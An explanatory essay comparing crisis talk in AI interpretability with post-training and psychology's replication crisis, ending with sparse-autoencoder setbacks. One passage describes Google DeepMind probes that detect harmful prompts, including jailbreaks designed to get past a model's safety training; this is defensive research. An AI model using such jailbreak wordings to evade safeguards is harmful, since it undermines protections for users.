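# Why some AI subfields declare crises and others with similar setbacks do not

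## The question and the terms it needs

Every subfield of artificial intelligence (AI) research produces bad results from time to time. In some subfields, researchers respond by saying publicly that something is wrong with their field, while in others they fix what they can and carry on. The difference matters to outsiders because they often have little to judge a subfield by except what its members say about it.

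Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford University, wrote in 2026 that interpretability researchers do more "hand-wringing about methods, beliefs, and minor research setbacks" than people in any other part of AI. Interpretability is the study of why neural networks behave as they do, and Potts made the claim in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a rap song he had written about the field. He compares these researchers with those in post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Post-training researchers also faced reports that test questions had leaked into the training data behind some supposed breakthroughs, and that the training added little to the underlying model, though other papers reported the opposite. By Potts's account, they declared no crisis and went on making progress.

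Potts attributes the hand-wringing in interpretability to the field still working out its true goals. He does not concede that it is in worse shape than the rest of AI, and he thinks other areas would benefit from more introspection.

Potts gives no count of crisis statements in any subfield, so this is the observation of a well-placed insider who has a stake in the matter. He helped write *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark on which a fashionable interpretability method lost to very simple ones, and he has worked on a competing method. "Crisis" may also be too strong a word for what happened in interpretability. The main document he points to is a December 2025 post led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. According to Potts, the post argued that the original research plan had achieved too little and that it was time for a more pragmatic one, which is a change of plan but not obviously a declaration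 that the field is broken.

### Four subfields and what their researchers do

Interpretability "seeks to explain modern machine learning systems" (*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026). Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to reverse-engineer the computation. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and the researchers want to know what those numbers represent. Potts gives an example of the daily work. A model reads "2 * (3 + 5) =" and answers 16. The researcher suspects that one set of activations holds the inner sum, 8. She runs the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", where the inner sum is 3, and copies those activations from this run into the first one. If she is right, the model now answers 6, because it is computing 2 × 3. Her guess gains support if this works on many such pairs.

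Much of the recent argument in interpretability concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations in a form people can hopefully read. In symbols:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)
x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the original list of activations and h is a much longer list. The function f sets some values to zero (in the simplest version, the negative ones), and training pushes most of h towards zero. The second line computes an approximation of x from h, using learned weights W and offsets b. Researchers hope that each active entry of h, called a feature, stands for something a person can name. They can also increase a feature's value by hand, which they call steering. When Anthropic amplified the features for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, the model mentioned the bridge in most of its responses.

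Evaluation is research on measuring what AI systems can do and how they behave, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A researcher might write a few hundred chemistry questions, pay chemists to check the answers and test a dozen models on them. She might then have to check whether the lowest-scoring model got the chemistry wrong or only put its answers in the wrong format. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) lists the usual problems: a popular benchmark is more likely to leak into training data, strong models eventually score near its maximum, and developers can game it.

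Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In a typical experiment, a simulated two-legged figure earns points for distance walked and loses them for falling over. The researcher changes one part of the learning rule, repeats the training from several random starting points, and compares the scores. She needs the repeats because luck alone can make one run succeed and another fail.

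Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Much of it is RL, where the reward comes from human preferences between two answers or from an automatic check of a sum or a program. For example, a researcher might train a model on several thousand maths problems with known answers, then test it on problems it hasn't seen. Because the methods overlap so much, any difference in how researchers in the two fields respond to setbacks is unlikely to come from technique alone.

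### How a result can fail

A setback is a published result that undercuts a claim, method or measure that a subfield had relied on. It often comes from running a check that earlier work left out.

One such check is a baseline, a simpler method that a new method must beat. *AxBench* used prompting as a baseline and found that asking a model in plain words to talk about a topic steered it better than adjusting its SAE features did.

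A random control replaces the component being tested with noise. If the method still "succeeds", its results don't establish what its users claimed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar test on a language model whose weights were random numbers. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could still sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative with some success. The model had learned nothing about films, so similar success on a trained model is weak evidence that it learned the concept in training.

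Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the solutions to a maths contest may do well on that contest without being very good at maths.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality people take it to measure. A model that passes a medical licensing exam can answer exam questions, but it may or may not work well with patients.

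Researchers can also repeat a study to see whether its finding holds, which is called replication. Reproduction, more narrowly, means getting the same result from the same data and code. A finding that depends on one lucky starting point can be reproduced exactly even if it never replicates.

The damage a setback does depends on which claims relied on the result. SAEs could be poor tools for steering and still be good for something else, whereas a benchmark that measures the wrong thing undermines every claim based on it. Evidential failure is the overall damage, meaning the extent to which a field's published evidence does not support its main claims, regardless of what its members say.

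### What counts as a crisis

The best-known account of scientific crisis comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared stock of theories, instruments and model solutions. Scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away where they can. A crisis comes when especially troublesome anomalies accumulate and confidence in the paradigm fails widely. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, first published in 1962, Kuhn lists symptoms including "pronounced professional insecurity" and many competing versions of the theory. He says that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory of burning as there were chemists working on gases.

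On this account, staying calm about a bad result is normal and sometimes right. For sixty years, Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. Few people took proposals to change the law of gravity seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Physicists were just as calm about a discrepancy in Mercury's motion that did require a new theory, general relativity, so an observer can learn very little from calm alone.

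Kuhn's sense of "crisis" fits interpretability badly, though. He called a young science "pre-paradigm" when its members had not yet agreed on questions, methods and standards of success. Potts describes interpretability in much the same terms, and such a field has no shared framework to lose confidence in. Kuhn also believed that scientists hardly ever admit to a crisis themselves, but Sturm and Mülberger (2011) show in *Crisis discussions in psychology* that he was wrong. Physicists and mathematicians declared crises in the 1920s, and psychologists have done so repeatedly, often without any serious clash between theory and data.

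A looser definition works better for AI. Lakens (2025), in *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, follows the psychologist Goertzen in saying that people who use the word "crisis" mean their discipline has a fundamental and serious problem. A crisis declaration is then a public statement that a field has such a problem. It still matters which problem the declaration refers to. Nelson, Ichikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the discursive dimensions of the reproducibility crisis*, note that people have used "reproducibility crisis" to refer to impure laboratory reagents, inaccessible computer code and the incentives of academic life in general.

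Lakens then separates two things that the word "crisis" conflates: how serious a field's members feel the problem is, and how real it is. These can vary independently. He writes that members could talk themselves into a crisis over nothing, or remain "blissfully unconcerned" about fundamental faults. The other two combinations are concern about a real problem and a lack of concern where there is no problem.

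| | The problem is real | There is little or no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Members feel it is serious | Justified alarm | False alarm |
| Members do not | Complacency | Justified calm |

If Potts is right that interpretability is in no worse shape than post-training but worries its researchers far more, then interpretability researchers are overreacting, post-training researchers are complacent, or both. His wish for more introspection elsewhere suggests that he suspects at least some complacency.

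It is hard to tell from outside how many researchers feel their field is in crisis, and reading only the alarmed articles can lead to an overestimate. Lakens cites a survey from the end of social psychology's first crisis, in which 87.6% of active researchers agreed that social psychologists had shown much concern over their discipline, but only 34.1% agreed that there was a crisis. Sturm and Mülberger also think that most likely only a minority of psychologists perceive a crisis.

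It therefore helps to grade public responses by how much of the field's existing work the speaker is prepared to give up.

1. A correction amends a particular result and leaves the rest alone. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replied to *AxBench* that SAEs do about as well as one of its fine-tuning baselines if researchers choose the labels for the features differently.
2. A call for reform accepts the field's aims and asks for better practice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) wants researchers to state exactly which causal quantity they are estimating, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* wants them to judge work by the decisions it makes possible.
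3. In a change of programme, researchers drop an aim or a main method. The notes to a July 2025 interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin describe how Nanda moved from hoping to reverse-engineer AI models fully to seeing mechanistic interpretability as "one useful tool among many".
4. A declared crisis says that the problem is fundamental and serious. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) comes close. It describes explainable AI, an older neighbour of interpretability, as stalled in a "quandary or impasse" and in need of fundamental reconceptualisation.

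The steps are not perfectly even. A team can change its programme without criticising anyone, and a call for reform can be scathing.

Each response also needs a label for who made it. An insider is someone whose own research depends on the claims or methods in question. The same person can be an insider on one matter and a competitor on another. Potts, for example, is an insider on interpretability and a competitor on SAEs. Sturm and Mülberger found that psychologists accepted crisis declarations more readily from recognised researchers, and dismissed some philosophers as non-experts. Potts says that most negative evaluations of SAEs similarly had little effect until influential insiders began to voice doubts, and that opinion then swung abruptly and too far.

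### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is evidential failure, meaning that researchers declare a crisis when the evidence for their main claims has collapsed. If that is right, the subfields that talk most about crisis should have the worst evidence, and post-training, where there is little such talk, should have sounder results. Potts denies that this is true of interpretability.

His own explanation is that goals are unsettled, and Kuhn suggests how this could lead to talk of crisis. When researchers share a framework, failing to solve a puzzle "discredits only the scientist and not the theory". If they don't agree on what success would look like, the same failure makes them wonder whether they were asking the right question. Crisis talk should then be common wherever researchers disagree about aims, even if the setbacks are small, and it should fade once they settle on a common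 measure.

Funding and career incentives could also explain the difference, by changing how much researchers stand to lose by speaking up. If so, we would expect researchers in rich subfields with products to sell to keep quiet about failures that others would publicise, and people who declare a crisis to tend to have a replacement on offer. Sturm and Mülberger observed that people who declared crises in psychology typically promoted their own research agenda. This is weak evidence on its own, since an honest critic would also propose a remedy.

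The last candidate is a safety purpose, meaning that researchers justify the work by its use in preventing harm from AI systems. These researchers need their methods to work in time. Potts says that fully reverse-engineering a large language model might take 40 years, or 400, and that Nanda's group spent about four years trying. But he grants that pursuing smaller wins makes more sense if the motive is safety. If this explanation is right, safety-minded researchers will abandon a disappointing method sooner than colleagues who study it out of curiosity, and researchers in subfields without a safety purpose will react more calmly to equal setbacks.

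More than one of these explanations could be true. Interpretability has unsettled goals, and many of its researchers pursue it for safety reasons, so its history alone is not enough to separate those two explanations. Doing so would require a subfield with only one of these features.

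## Why psychology declared a replication crisis and other sciences did not

Social psychologists declared a crisis in their field in the 1960s and 1970s and again in the 2010s, with many of the same complaints. But failed replications went from a minor complaint in the first crisis to the main one in the second. Unless the research had become much less reliable in between, something else must explain why replication became the main complaint. Economists and sociologists face many of the same problems as psychologists but have talked much less about a crisis.

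### The same complaints, forty years apart

Lakens compares the two periods by quoting at length from articles written during each. He has a stake in the comparison because he and the psychologist Brian Nosek edited a 2014 collection of replications that set off one of the angriest disputes of the second crisis.

The first crisis began with psychologists' fears that experimenters were influencing their subjects' behaviour and that laboratory results meant little in ordinary life. They also argued over the ethics of studies like Stanley Milgram's, which deceived people into thinking they were giving a stranger electric shocks. The second crisis began in 2011, when Daryl Bem published what looked like evidence that people can sense the future. In both periods authors complained about weak theory and unreliable findings, and blamed academic incentives.

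Lakens suggests that a crisis helps people raise issues that have bothered them for years. They are still raising them. In *The Replication Crisis in Psychology*, Nielsen (2026) argues that psychology's trouble with replication reflects theoretical, historical, political and institutional problems as well as poor methods.

Psychologists resolved the ethical complaint by adopting rules for experiments on people and a system of ethical review, but they did not resolve the complaint about replication. In 1976 the journal editor Anthony Greenwald wrote that there might be a crisis because researchers so often struggled to repeat published work. He couldn't say how bad the problem was, since most of them never reported their failures publicly. Lakens found several similar statements from the period, but none of the writers named a finding that had failed to replicate. At the end of this period,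 34.1% of surveyed researchers still saw a crisis, although nobody had measured a replication rate.

### Five things that changed

Lakens gives five reasons why failed replications drew so much more attention the second time.

One reason is that famous findings failed in public. John Bargh and his colleagues had reported that people walk more slowly after seeing words about old age. Stéphane Doyen's team repeated the study, timed the walkers with an automatic sensor and found no effect. The effect came back when human experimenters used stopwatches, which suggests that the experimenters influenced the result. According to Lakens, psychologists had known informally for years that some highly cited results didn't hold up, but around 2006 it felt practically impossible to publish a study showing this. Doyen's paper was hard to publish too, because the same reviewer kept criticising it wherever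 the team submitted it. It appeared in 2012 in *PLOS ONE*, an online journal that judges papers on rigour rather than novelty.

The disputes also moved online. Bargh answered Doyen with a blog post titled "Nothing in their heads", suggesting that incompetent researchers could be one cause of failed replications. After the 2014 collection came out, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert called people who did replications "shameless little bullies". The first crisis also had hostile exchanges, for example over Stanley Schachter's theory of emotion, but those took place in peer-reviewed journals, and Lakens thinks they left no lasting impression on the field.

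Psychologists had also learned how easily ordinary research habits produce false positives, or apparent effects where none exists. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant has a 23% chance of a false positive (1 − 0.95⁵), even though each test looks sound by itself. Bem's paper contained nine studies, which would normally have been very convincing, but most psychologists decided that methods that could show that people sense the future must be flawed.

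A later example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Researchers had tested it 198 times, and the results seemed to support it. Two large replications, with 2,141 and 3,531 participants, then found an effect close to zero. Psychologists who had done some of the original research ran the larger one.

Lakens's fourth reason is that it became acceptable to say a published finding was false. During the first crisis, most psychologists followed Murray Sidman, who held that a failed replication shows only that researchers don't yet know what conditions the effect requires. Anyone who failed to replicate a finding therefore had to find the missing condition. Nobody demanded this of the people who failed to replicate Bem, since almost nobody believed the effect existed. This made it easier to publish other failed replications without explaining them.

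Finally, researchers measured the problem. In the Reproducibility Project, which reported in 2015, 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies. People were shocked that 97% of the original studies had found significant results but only 36% of the replications did (Stevens, 2017, *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology*). Some of these failures may have been the replicators' fault. A later project repeated ten of the failed replications with changes the original authors had asked for. Two now succeeded, though with tiny effects, six failed again and two were unclear.

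These changes came within a few years of each other, so Lakens can't say how much each one contributed. Nor does anyone know what the replication rate would have been in 1975, so the research may really have got worse. But Lakens quotes Harold Pashler and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers writing in 2012 that psychology certainly appeared to be in a crisis of confidence. The 36% figure came out three years later, so it can't have started the alarm, though it may have added to it.

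### Peng's argument from expectations

The biostatistician Peng (2016), in *A Simple Explanation for the Replication Crisis in Science*, asked why the crisis affected some sciences more than others. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The causes people usually give, such as pressure to publish and a taste for novel findings, are common to every science.
2. The crisis is not evenly spread, so these causes can't be the whole explanation.
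3. In a field with little basic theory, researchers have less to guide them towards ideas that are likely to be true, and more of their findings will be wrong.
4. In a field with a tradition of controlled experiments, people expect each finding to be right, because they regard such experiments as the best evidence available.
5. People are alarmed when findings replicate much less often than they expected.

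Crises should therefore be concentrated in fields with many controlled experiments and little theory. Peng lists psychology and clinical medicine among the fields in trouble.

The point about theory has a statistical basis, which Hudson (2021), in *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?*, also discusses. Let π be the share of tested ideas that are true, α the chance that a study of a false idea gives a positive result, and w the chance that a study of a true idea does. The share of positive results that are false is then

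α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + wπ]

Suppose the significance threshold α is 0.05 and statistical power w is 0.8. If theory is good enough that half the ideas researchers test are true, about 6% of their positive results will be false. If only one idea in ten is true, 36% will be false, even if every researcher is honest and careful.

Peng contrasts psychology with astronomy and epidemiology, where researchers mostly observe things they can't control and know how easily a single observational study can mislead. Peng, who works on air pollution, says that for decades people found it hard to believe that it harmed health, until studies all over the world had found the same association. He writes that there can't be much of a replication crisis when "nobody believes the findings in the first place".

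In Peng's account, a field can stay calm because its researchers never trusted individual results very much, rather than because they are complacent or have good evidence. But Peng offers no data. He sorted the sciences by his own reading of the literature, and he calls his table crude. His two conditions also held in the social psychology of the 1970s, when failed replications caused little stir. They may explain which fields have crises, but Lakens's changes are a better guide to when those crises happen.

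### Gelman's five factors

The statistician Andrew Gelman addressed the same question in *Why Does the Replication Crisis Seem Worse in Psychology?* (2016), an article in Slate magazine. The psychologist Susan Fiske had just compared online critics of published work to "methodological terrorists". Days later Dana Carney, who had helped write a famous study of "power poses", announced that she no longer believed in the effect. Gelman, himself an online critic, named five features of psychology that help explain why people heard so much about its failures.

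Psychologists are unusually sophisticated about measurement. They study things like intelligence and motivation, which nobody can observe directly, so they have had to think hard about construct validity. Gelman points out that Paul Meehl raised serious questions about psychology's methods in the 1960s, when people in other fields still expected randomised experiments to solve everything.

Researchers are also overconfident about experiments and surveys, for much the same reason Peng gives. A clean design makes it hard for them to imagine that anything could have gone wrong.

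Another reason is that psychology is open to outside criticism. Outsiders can usually get psychological data, or at least find the mistakes in a published paper, and psychologists will often listen to them. Gelman calls economists notoriously resistant to ideas from other fields, and he says people in medicine have huge financial incentives to suppress negative results and silence critics.

Psychology's failures involved prominent people. Gelman thinks such controversies in other sciences usually concern fringe figures. In psychology they concerned Bargh, Fiske, Roy Baumeister and Carol Dweck, who were leaders of the field, so nobody could dismiss them as a few bad researchers.

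Psychology is popular with the public. People can follow the experiments, and most of the findings are not politically controversial, so journalists tended to present psychologists as bold discoverers without interviewing a critic.

Two of these factors, measurement skill and openness, are strengths. If Gelman is right about them, a crisis declaration may show that a field's members are good at finding their own mistakes. But skill alone was evidently not enough to produce a declaration. *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek et al., 2022) notes that methodologists had been warning about small samples, selective publication and the lack of replications for decades before the 2010s.

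### Two fields that fit badly

Economics is hard to reconcile with the view that researchers declare a crisis when their findings fail, although for some time it seemed to support that view. *The role of replication studies in ecology* (2020) put the success rate of replications at 67% to 78% in economics, 36% to 62% in psychology and 11% to 49% in preclinical biomedicine, depending on the study and the measure of success. Economists seemed to be calm because their results replicated more often. Consistent with Peng, Rich (2024) wrote in *The Whys and Hows of Theory* that the formal theory economists share seems to protect them from a large replication crisis.

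But the economics figures came from a single project that repeated 18 laboratory experiments, and most economics is not done in a laboratory. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader project in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeating work from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction.

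| Field | Papers repeated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% |

Economics had the lowest replication rate, but the differences between fields are well within what chance could produce. With 24 papers, the true rate for economics could plausibly be anywhere from the low twenties to about 60%. The team also repeated only those studies for which it could find willing researchers and enough resources. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, adds that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a finding has replicated. These results therefore don't show that economics is worse than psychology, but they make it hard to argue that much worse problems in psychology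 explain why psychologists declared a crisis and economists and sociologists did not.

The economists didn't have these numbers in 2016, so their calm was reasonable then, even if it now looks complacent.

Peng's argument holds only in part. On this evidence, theory does not seem to have given economists more reliable findings, but it may have made the failures matter less. Rich describes economists as building up a library of related models, each of which leaves something out, and an economist who works this way depends less on any one empirical result. Expectations may also differ for a simpler reason. Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner (2021), in *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, say that many social and behavioural scientists spent over half a century copying the methods of physics and chemistry, although human behaviour is far less regular than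 what physicists study. They want the standard for research to depend on how complex its subject is. Tyner and colleagues come close to Peng's view when they write that the problem is "not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence".

Biomedical researchers raised the alarm about replication at about the same time as psychologists did. This is a problem for Gelman's explanation that secrecy and commercial interests keep failures quiet. Scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in cancer and blood research and, by Hudson's account, succeeded with six. A company that plans to spend money developing a drug has good reason to find out whether the science behind it is true.

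Chung, Ichikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Psychology Exceptionalism and the Multiple Discovery of the Replication Crisis*, criticise explanations of the crisis that rely on what is peculiar to psychology. They compared commentaries from psychology and biomedicine and found the same concerns about weak peer review, secretive methods and data, and bad incentives in both from the early years onwards. When people in separate fields reach the same conclusion almost at once, they argue, the cause is probably something the fields share. This doesn't refute Gelman, who was explaining why psychology got most of the attention, but it does mean that psychology was not the only science whose members declared a crisis, and that a field can have one without being especially open.

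### A shared story and how many believe it

Nelson and colleagues, from the same research group, collected 353 articles about a reproducibility crisis in psychology and biomedicine and coded each one for what its author saw as the signs, sources, solutions and stakes of the crisis. Most of the articles gave a similar account, centered on a lack of transparency, misaligned incentives and a bad publishing culture, although the researchers had expected to find several separate conversations. Smaller groups of articles focused on faulty laboratory materials, statistics, or the natural variability of living things.

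This result gives some support to Peng's first premise. If psychologists and biomedical researchers blame the same incentives, and scientists elsewhere work under those incentives too, then the standard diagnosis can't explain why only some fields declare a crisis.

Nelson and colleagues chose their articles to be as varied as possible, so the collection can't show how common each view is. It also leaves out fields that had setbacks but never described them as a crisis. Their reason for excluding computer science matters for AI. Scientists there had discussed reproducibility extensively but the popular press had not, so an outsider who relied on newspapers would have thought that computer scientists had nothing to worry about.

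*Crisis or self-correction*, an essay on how the media cover science, calls the "science is broken/in crisis" storyline unwarranted. Journalists do not seem to be solely responsible for it, because Nelson and colleagues found that journalists and scientists mostly wrote about the same themes to the same extent. The two groups disagreed most clearly in popular articles about psychology, where journalists argued that there was a crisis and psychologists replied that human behaviour is too variable for every result to repeat.

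The usual evidence that scientists believe in a crisis is a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 researchers. Of these, 52% said there was a "significant" crisis, 38% said there was a "slight" one, 3% said there was none and 7% didn't know. It is too generous to add the first two figures and report that 90% of scientists see a crisis, as people often do, because a slight problem isn't a crisis in any useful sense. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (2024) repeated the question, while admitting that "slight crisis" is a bit of an oxymoron. In that survey, 27% chose "significant" and 45% chose "slight", whereas 60% of the *Nature* respondents who worked in medicine had chosen "significant". Belief in a crisis may have declined, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

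Fanelli (2018), in *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis*, points out that the *Nature* survey did not use a random sample, and rejects the conclusion that science is in crisis. He reads the evidence as showing that bad practices do not distort most of the literature, vary a great deal between subfields, and are not getting worse. Surveys suggest that 1% to 2% of scientists have made up or falsified data at least once, and one analysis of medical papers estimated that 14% of the positive findings were false. He argues that most published findings in psychology could be false only if far fewer than half of the ideas psychologists test were true, which he finds unrealistic because most research builds on earlier theory and results. He also thinks talk of crisis does harm by making young researchers cynical and giving people hostile to science an argument against it.

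Fanelli and Peng disagree about how much theory there is to build on, and neither measures it. Later evidence has also weakened Fanelli's case. In 2018 he could call the large replication projects "either reassuring or inconclusive", but Tyner and colleagues have since found that only about half of the papers they repeated held up, and that the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10. Part of his objection is to the claim that the problem is getting worse, which most crisis declarations don't need to make. A problem can be fundamental and serious without getting worse, and psychology's seems to have existed for decades.

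His point about subfields is better supported. Lakens likewise reports that many social psychologists think the criticism applies to some lines of research and not to others, so a declaration about a whole field may describe only part of it. People also disagree on what to call the 2010s in psychology, and Nosek and colleagues list writers who described the decade as a crisis, a revolution or a renaissance.

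### What to carry over to AI

Four causes other than the size of the failure could explain why some AI subfields declare crises and others do not. Researchers' expectations have the best support, because they help explain both the alarm in psychology and the calm in fields with similar replication rates. In AI, this means checking how much researchers had trusted a method or a score before it failed, and how much other work they had built on it.

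The case for openness is weaker, given what happened in biomedicine. Access to models, code and data probably still matters, because outsiders need it to find mistakes, and people can't raise an alarm about failures they haven't detected.

Prominent insiders can make a setback harder to ignore in two ways. In psychology, they were mostly the people whose findings failed to replicate, although Carney also disowned her own. In Potts's account of interpretability, they were the critics whose doubts finally changed people's minds. Only the second way requires a leading researcher to speak up.

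The role of fast public channels is the hardest to assess, because blogs and social media arrived in psychology at the same time as the other changes. Researchers in every AI subfield now have these channels, so access alone can't explain why those in some subfields are more vocal than others. Subfields could differ in how much their researchers argue about failures on these channels rather than in journals, at conferences or in private.

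## Interpretability: negative results and public changes of course

In early 2025, several teams found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, did worse than much simpler methods. By March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had publicly deprioritized them. Many interpretability researchers had trusted SAEs a great deal, and in psychology, similar trust in findings had made failures more alarming.

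### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. In symbols, a list of activations x with n entries is roughly

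x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here each f is the direction of one concept, each a is the amount of that concept present, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the amounts are zero.

Researchers use an SAE to work backwards from x to the directions and amounts. The encoder, the first of the two equations given earlier, produces the list of feature values h. The decoder, the second equation, contains one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's value and adds the results to get the reconstruction x′. If training has found the right directions, each active feature should stand for one concept in the model.

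The lists are very long. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations with 2,304 entries, aiming for 80 to 320 active features at a time.

Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training simply adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁

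The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in h, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses, so every active feature adds to the loss.

Reducing one of these terms tends to increase the other. With λ at zero, the SAE has more than enough features to copy x exactly, but the copy may be no easier to read than the original. With a large λ, few features are active, so the list is easier to read, but the reconstruction leaves out more of x. If a passage involves thirty concepts and the penalty allows only twenty active features, some concepts must disappear or share a feature, and a researcher who studies the features is studying a simplified version of the model. Newer designs such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest entries of h, control sparsity in other ways but still face this trade-off.

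The loss also doesn't determine a unique set of features. Potts points out that the penalty is the same whether a concept has one feature with a value of 2 or two features with a value of 1 each. An SAE can therefore split a concept in ways that have nothing to do with the model, which makes it harder to claim that the features are the model's own concepts.

Finally, the features come without names. Researchers usually show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask it to describe the feature. They then check how well a model can use that description to predict where else the feature is active. The resulting automated interpretability score became a standard measure of SAE quality.

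### Why the field converged on SAEs

Most older methods required researchers to know what they were looking for. SAEs offered a way to find concepts nobody had thought of. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team recalled hoping that SAEs might lead to a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other problems in interpretability easier.

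The early results were encouraging. In 2023, researchers found features for DNA sequences, legal language and the like in small models, and within a year or so others had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration followed in May 2024. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic science on them. Potts says that from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, people treated SAEs as the whole field when they were only one of its tools.

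SAEs also gave researchers a number to improve, since they could compare designs by how accurately each reconstructed activations with the same number of active features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, having this number helped lead the team astray, because nobody knew how a slightly smaller error related to what SAEs could do.

There was little evidence that SAEs were better than the alternatives. In August 2024, Potts publicly called the convergence on SAEs premature, noting that no record of empirical successes justified it. Anthropic had not compared its Golden Gate features with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge.

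Google DeepMind then made the method much easier to test by releasing a free set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Potts estimates that retraining them would cost more than $200,000 in computing. Several of the negative results below come from people who used this release, which supports the idea that openness helps outsiders find a field's mistakes.

### Steering loses to prompting

*AxBench* tested steering on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. For SAEs, it added a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model wrote. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that got zero on any of them, for example by including the concept but ignoring the instruction, got zero overall.

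The team also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
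| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference-in-means result probably reflects worst on SAEs. The method takes the average activations over 72 texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over 72 texts that don't. The resulting direction was better than the SAE's at both tasks, and it takes almost no compute to find.

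The team acknowledged that the SAEs' poor performance was at least partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. When the team used its own labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But that was only about as good as a word-counting classifier, which scored 0.914, and steering got slightly worse.

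*AxBench* was a setback for steering by activations in general, not only for SAEs. Linear probes steered even worse than SAEs, and on average no method that edited activations, including the team's own, came close to prompting. SAEs probably got most of the attention because researchers had invested most in them.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test SAEs on a task that people outside interpretability would care about. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safety training.

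They predicted that a probe using only a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which uses all of a model's activations and could fit accidental patterns in its training data. The SAE probe should rely on the concepts that matter.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including new jailbreaks. Some prompts were innocent but contained harmful text, such as requests to repeat a harmful passage in capital letters. The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extra training on chat data improved the SAEs but closed only about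 half the gap with the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x′ instead of the original activations. Its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The Gemma Scope SAEs had evidently lost some information the probe needed, so the trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness had a practical downside.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting the SAEs' features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. They also became less sure that a perfect SAE should have beaten the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

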